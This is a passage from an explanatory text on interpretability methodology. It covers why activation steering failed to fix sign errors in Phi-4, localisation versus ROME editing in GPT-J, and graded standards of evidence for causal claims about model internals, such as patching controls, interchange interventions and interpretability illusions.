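The researchers found that no single head accounted for the wrong sign, but they tested only part of the network. They removed 5 to 12 candidate heads per model, all in late layers and only at the position just before the sign. The paper gives 0.46 logits as the largest effect of a single head, although an appendix reports −1.01 and +1.36 for two Gemma heads on integrals. An earlier head might still have attended to the wrong term or failed to pass on information about which sign was needed. In that case, the late MLP layers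 would have written the wrong sign because of an earlier error in attention.

### Why Phi-4 barely responded

The redundancy that Agarwal and colleagues blame could keep steering from correcting Phi-4's errors. Suppose 15 layers each add 1.2 logits to the minus sign's lead, for a total of 18. Steering two of them with $\alpha = 3$ changes each one's contribution from +1.2 to −2.4, which still leaves a lead of 10.8. If only two layers produced the lead, adding 3 logits each, the same steering would change it from 6 to −12 and flip the predicted sign.

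This simple model roughly fits the measurements. On determinants, Phi-4's median lead in the first batch was 17.8 logits, and the correction left about 58% of the original lead. The only two errors that flipped in that batch had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits. In most other models, the typical lead was about 0.5 to 7.5 logits.

Redundancy alone doesn't predict which models resist correction. In Qwen's determinants, steering a single layer flipped at most one of 143 errors, which suggests redundancy there too, but steering two layers flipped 11 of 39 wrongly written minuses. Llama's layers most clearly amplified whichever sign the model had already chosen, yet Llama had the highest flip rate. This counts against the researchers' other suggestion, that such layers are harder to correct than layers with a fixed preference for minus. The size of the wrong sign's lead, and the share of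 it that the steered layers contribute, seem to explain the results better.

Phi-4 is also "well localised" only in the sense that its lead peaks late. Disabling its five chosen layers lowered the lead on held-out determinants by 0.19 logits, while disabling five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. Replacing the outputs of the 15 most-credited layers with their average outputs lowered it by only 1.34. Other layers may have compensated, or the averages may have preserved a push towards the minus sign shared by most cases. Either way, the evidence about which layers carry the sign is weaker for Phi-4 than its late peaks suggest.

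### Editing facts where they are not stored

In an earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap when they changed a model's parameters instead of its activations. They used 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. To locate a fact such as Paris being in France, they added noise to the tokens for "Paris", restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited one MLP layer with a method called ROME to make the model state a false fact instead. If the location of a fact determines where to edit it, these edits should work best at the layers where restoring the outputs had the largest effect.

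Edits did not work better in the layers where localisation suggested a fact was stored. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the localisation results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the localisation results raised this only to 94.8%. The editing method ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, although many facts seemed to be stored elsewhere.

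When nearly all edits succeed, their success varies little, which partly accounts for the weak correlation. But Hase and colleagues also tried less reliable editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The localisation results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. They were most useful when the edit had to work on the same noisy input as the localisation test, which suggests that localising a fact and editing it are normally different problems.

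Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. In Phi-4, by contrast, other layers seem to have outweighed the edit. ROME adjusts a layer's parameters to make the false answer as likely as possible, whereas subtracting a direction can only remove or reverse a multiple of what the chosen layers already write. Redundancy can therefore let a strong edit succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, and make a limited edit fail at layers that help write the sign. These experiments edited MLP layers, but backup heads can cause the same problem for attention.

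### What success and failure allow one to infer

Successful corrections are still useful evidence. An intervention with good controls shows that the thing it changed can affect the answer. The random directions and the undamaged pluses in Llama are strong evidence that the sign direction carries "minus", whether or not it is a useful repair. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that their localisation test may correctly show where a model carries a fact even if it doesn't help anyone decide where to edit.

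A change that corrects the answer does not necessarily act on what caused the error. The evidence for a cause is stronger when an intervention undoes a specific difference between a correct run and a faulty one, leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and produces the error when reversed. This makes the reverse swap the most persuasive part of Sandoval's study, though it needs to be repeated on more questions, with a clear account of what was swapped between the runs.

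A failed correction is harder to interpret because the component may be irrelevant, the change may have been too weak, other components may have done the same job, or the intervention may have damaged the model. When Sandoval copied whole layers and got gibberish, the result did not show whether those layers were responsible. In Phi-4, the correction lowered the minus sign's lead by an average of 8.8 logits on determinants but flipped only 6 of 173 errors, so looking only at the answers would have missed a large causal effect.

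A failed correction counts against a suspected cause when the intervention is shown to have removed that cause and the error remains. The test of format tokens came close to meeting this condition, because it brought their share of attention into the range of the working format and the model still chose 9.11. Even so, a second cause alone could have kept the answer wrong.

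## Evidence that would establish a cause

Suppose someone claims that the model answered "Kim" because a "hospital" feature raised one head's attention score for that name. This claim has four parts: the head affected the answer, its score for "Kim" affected the answer, the feature raised that score, and no other account explains the error as well. Researchers often have evidence for one part but write as if they had it for all four. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the experiments had shown.

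The tests below start with the weakest evidence. They use the invented prompt from earlier, "The doctor is Lee. The hospital porter is Kim. The doctor's name is", where the head gives "Lee" a score of 4 and "Kim" a score of 5. In a matched prompt that the model gets right, the porter works at a hotel and the head gives "Kim" a score of 2.

### From a difference to a dependence

Kim's attention weight is 0.71 in the hospital prompt and 0.11 in the hotel prompt, so the head is worth testing. As a control, one can measure how much the weight varies between pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. If it varies just as much there, the difference probably has little to do with the error. The usual mistake is to stop here without testing the head. This is a mistake because a head can read from the wrong token without affecting the answer.

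The next step is to show that the feature is necessary for the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. The behaviour here is the error, so the test is to remove the "hospital" feature from Kim's key in the faulty run. This is the denoising experiment from earlier, which tests sufficiency when one is explaining the right answer instead of the error. Removing an unrelated feature of the same size is a suitable control.

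If the model still answers "Kim" without the feature, either the error didn't depend on it or a duplicate had the same effect, so it's worth removing suspected duplicates too before rejecting the claim. An effect averaged over many prompts doesn't show that this particular answer depended on the feature. Showing that requires rerunning this prompt with only the feature removed and reporting what was held fixed, including whether later heads could respond to the change.

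The reverse experiment, adding the feature to Kim's key in the hotel prompt, tests whether the feature is sufficient to cause the error. The model should now answer "Kim", and adding an unrelated feature of the same size should not have this effect. If the answer stays "Lee", the feature isn't enough to cause the error in that prompt. A change to "Kim" wouldn't show that the feature is the only possible cause, because any other feature that adds 3 to Kim's score would also work. Joshi and colleagues describe the step from "changing this produces the behaviour" to "this is the mechanism" as a recurring gap between claims and evidence.

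### Specificity and dose

An intervention may change the answer just by disturbing the model, so its effect should be compared with the effects of similar interventions elsewhere in the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Searching through attention heads carries the same risk. Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level should produce about seven positive results by chance. If the comparison uses 20 random sets of heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the suspected heads must have a larger effect than all 20 sets to pass at the 5% level.

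Removing a random direction is often too weak a control. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of the vector's length. The component along a direction fitted to the data may be much larger, so removing it would change the vector more, whatever the direction represents.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much a better control can matter. Three models chose a wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when told that an expert had chosen it. The paper then tested whether the models used this cue again when they later explained their answers. In one model, intervening on a direction that encoded the cue had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so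 at most about two-fifths of it was specific to the cue. Similarly, if the "hospital" direction has no larger effect than a direction fitted to shuffled prompts, there is no evidence that "hospital" matters.

A graded response is harder to produce by accident. The table shows the expected effect of removing the "hospital" feature in steps, assuming, as before, that full attention to "Lee" adds 2 to the logit difference, full attention to "Kim" subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 0.5.

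| Share of the feature left | Kim's score | Kim's weight | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.71 | −0.4 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 0.48 | +0.5 |
| One-third | 3 | 0.25 | +1.4 |
| None | 2 | 0.11 | +1.9 |

Repeating the same steps with an unrelated feature should leave the logit difference roughly unchanged. If the answer changes only after someone removes the "hospital" feature several times over, this account of the error is wrong or incomplete. The usual mistake is to keep increasing the strength of the intervention until the text changes, which Eftekharizadeh treats as a search for a favourable result. It's better to fix the strengths in advance and measure logits, since the text changes only when one token's logit overtakes another's.

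### The path and the source

Other components can also read the "hospital" feature at "Kim". To test the named path, a researcher removes the feature only from the input to this head's key. If that path caused the error, the answer should recover, and removing the feature everywhere except from that key should leave the error in place. If the results are reversed, a different path carried the effect. Removing the feature from another head's key is a useful control. People often skip these tests, patch the entire vector at "Kim", and credit the result to one head.

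Researchers must also explain how the feature got to "Kim". An earlier head may have read "hospital" and written the feature there. If so, removing what that head wrote along the feature's direction should lower Kim's score by about 3, while doing the same to other heads that write at "Kim" should have much less effect. If the score hardly changes, the feature came from elsewhere. Franco and colleagues' ACC++ can supply candidates from a single run, but a match between what one head writes and what another reads doesn't prove that this path mattered, which is why the Zambia case remains incomplete.

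### New prompts and repairs

A good explanation should also predict errors nobody has seen yet. If "hospital" attracts the head because it matches "doctor", then "The hospital cook is Kim" should also cause errors, but "The hotel cook is Kim" should not. If errors are equally common with both kinds of sentence, the explanation is wrong. The repeated-word diagnosis passed a stronger version of this test by predicting failures on inputs that didn't repeat any word.

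Researchers should write down such predictions before running the prompts, so that they can't drop the ones that turn out wrong. They should also say what they expect to carry over to new prompts. When Franco and colleagues traced the name task in several languages, they found that the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. A claim about which head is responsible may therefore hold in French even if a claim about which feature that head reads does not.

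The last test is a repair that changes only the proposed cause, here the interaction between "doctor" and "hospital" in this head. The repair should correct held-out errors and leave correct answers unchanged, including on prompts where "Kim" is right and prompts where the link between doctors and hospitals is useful. An equally large change to another pair of features should not correct the errors. The usual mistake is to test the repair only on errors, where a change that forces the right answer regardless of the prompt would also pass.

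### Formal versions of these tests

An interchange intervention is an activation patch that tests a prediction made from an explicit algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm finds the clause that mentions the doctor and then gives the name in that clause. Its intermediate variable is the clause number, and the hypothesis is that a certain direction at the last token stores this number. The researcher copies the value along this direction from a run on the source prompt into a run on the base prompt. With the same change, the algorithm uses the source prompt's clause number to pick a name from the base prompt, and that name is the predicted output.

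*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of cases in which the network, after the intervention, gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In these four invented cases, the base prompt has Lee in the first clause and Kim in the second.

| Doctor's clause in the base | Doctor's clause in the source | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
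|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Kim | Kim |
| 1 | 1 | Lee | Lee |
| 2 | 1 | Lee | Kim |
| 2 | 2 | Kim | Kim |

Three of the four answers match, so the accuracy is 75%. But a patch that did nothing would score 50%, because the algorithm predicts no change in two of the cases. In the other two, the network matched the prediction only once. It helps to report accuracy separately for cases where the algorithm predicts a change, and to use different names in the source prompts, as in the earlier check for copied answers.

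In causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, an algorithm correctly describes a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. An accuracy of 100% shows this only for the interventions the researchers tried.

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing everything that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the head makes an error whenever a medical word is next to the wrong name. The error should then remain when a researcher replaces Kim's key with the key of the wrong name from another text, such as "The clinic cleaner is Ann". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests of induction heads used the same reasoning. A hypothesis that treats every detail as important always passes because it allows no replacements, so a good score is stronger evidence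 when the hypothesis allows many replacements.

### Can a patch activate an unused pathway?

These methods can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives an example of a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the network returns $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

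With an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5, they hold (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the run with 5 into the run with 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this result if that direction stored the input, but the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. The output changed because the patch used variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally 0.

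The paper describes a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. Researchers trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the names, and patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Without the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer increased the difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream did much better, with a reduction of 140.7% that fell only to 127.5% in a similar test. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the other name.)

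Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such pathways as facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally solves 91.6% of them. From this they conclude that the experiment found no relevant structure. The original paper responds that several components usually share a task like this, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

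Their strongest objection is that the test also rejects the third unit, which does carry the input. When they patch only the part of its direction that can affect the output, they get 1.8 instead of 5, but they leave that part shorter than a unit vector. When that part is rescaled to length 1, as a patch along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this tiny network, because the output depends on only one direction. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small, by contrast, writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream.

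Before patching anything, a diagnostician can check whether the pathway was active in the faulty run by measuring what the direction contributes in the correct and faulty runs. If the contributions are the same, the direction may be a way to control the answer, but it doesn't explain the error.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the patch activates no dormant circuits and that the chosen components account for every causal path. Lin and Liu found that none of the ten papers they examined had a section dedicated to assumptions. They report the same for a further audit of 30 papers, but its coders saw only abstracts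 and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had such a section.

### Several explanations can fit the same results

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested the usual criteria on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the tests of causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

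When several explanations fit the evidence, the best response is to look for an experiment for which they predict different results. Suppose the feature at "Kim" might stand for hospitals as buildings or for medicine in general. Both explanations predict the original error, but only the second predicts an error after "The nurse's brother is Kim". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions when a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and a narrower set of allowed explanations when too many models fit the data. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one, and researchers should report all that remain.

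A related problem is that the map between an algorithm's variables and the network's activations can be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that methods based on causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. As long as the activations still distinguish the inputs, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the prompt from them, compute the proposed algorithm itself, and set the activations to values that lead to the predicted answer. The researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

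Restricting the map, for example to a single direction, makes this harder but not impossible. In the name task, the researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random matrices. The same search should therefore also be run on a network with random weights, and on held-out prompts. Only accuracy above the random-weight baseline is evidence for the algorithm.

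### Unusual activations and small samples

Interventions can also push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. For example, no input to the three-unit network could produce (3, 2, 1). Mean ablation and patching from real prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it, because normal values can still form an abnormal combination. Researchers can compare the patched vector with vectors from ordinary runs and check whether small changes are enough to produce the predicted effect.

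They should also report how much each intervention changed the model's activations. In Eftekharizadeh's study, a fourth model passed the control on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. The paper notes that this difference could explain the pass.

Estimates also vary with the choice of prompts. If a patch corrects 8 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts, different wordings and other settings shows how much the result depends on these choices. More prompts give a more precise estimate of an effect, but they don't help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same effect.

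### Causes in training

The tests so far concern what happened inside one trained model. They don't explain why training produced a head whose "doctor" queries match "hospital" keys. Examining the finished model can't show why, because different training histories could have led to the same parameters. An explanation makes a claim about what the model would have learned from different data or a different training procedure, so testing it requires changing one of these and training again.

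Perhaps the head confuses doctors and hospitals because they so often appear together in the training text. To test this, researchers could replace the passages that mention both with passages that mention only one, and retrain with everything else unchanged. As a control, they could replace the same number of unrelated passages. They should train each version with several random seeds and look for the "doctor" and "hospital" interaction in every head, since Xu found that different heads can perform the same function in different runs. If the interaction and the errors remain as common as before, the replaced passages were not the cause.

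Earlier sections described experiments of this kind. In one, training on more varied flip-flop strings made the errors much rarer. Saved checkpoints provide weaker evidence because they show when a mechanism appeared but not what produced it. Agarwal and colleagues found that Qwen's base model already settled on a sign in its late layers, so instruction tuning didn't create that pattern, but this doesn't show which part of the earlier training did. Fine-tuning a finished model on suspect passages can show that they can create the fault, but not that they did so originally. With very large models, researchers may only have the resources to retrain a smaller one, and the result may not carry over.

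### The strongest claim each result permits

Each row assumes that the results above it also hold, with their controls.

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Attention weights differ between the correct and faulty runs | The head is worth testing |
| Removing the feature removes the error | This error needed the feature, given what stayed fixed |
| Adding the feature to the correct run produces the error | The feature can cause the error in this context |
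| The effect exceeds matched controls and changes with the dose as predicted | The effect is specific to this feature |
| The effect depends on this head's key | The feature causes the error by changing where the head reads |
| Removing one earlier component's contribution removes the feature | That component is the source within this run |
| Predictions made in advance hold on new prompts, including new failures | The explanation holds for the kinds of prompts tested |
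| Changing only the cause repairs errors and spares correct answers | The cause is separable enough to repair |
| Retraining with only the suspected data changed prevents the fault | Those data caused the fault in this training setup |

In the sign-error study, the results for Llama reach the middle of this list. The controls, which used random directions and other layers, support the claim that the sign direction helps determine the written sign. The change didn't repair the fault, because it also made correct minuses wrong, and the study doesn't establish why the model favoured a minus.

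An earlier attention error also remains possible. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an inherited error would have been visible in the middle of the network, but their readout could only detect a preference for one sign token over the other. To test for a faulty earlier head, they would need to patch the paths from earlier heads into the late MLP layers and check whether this restores the correct sign.
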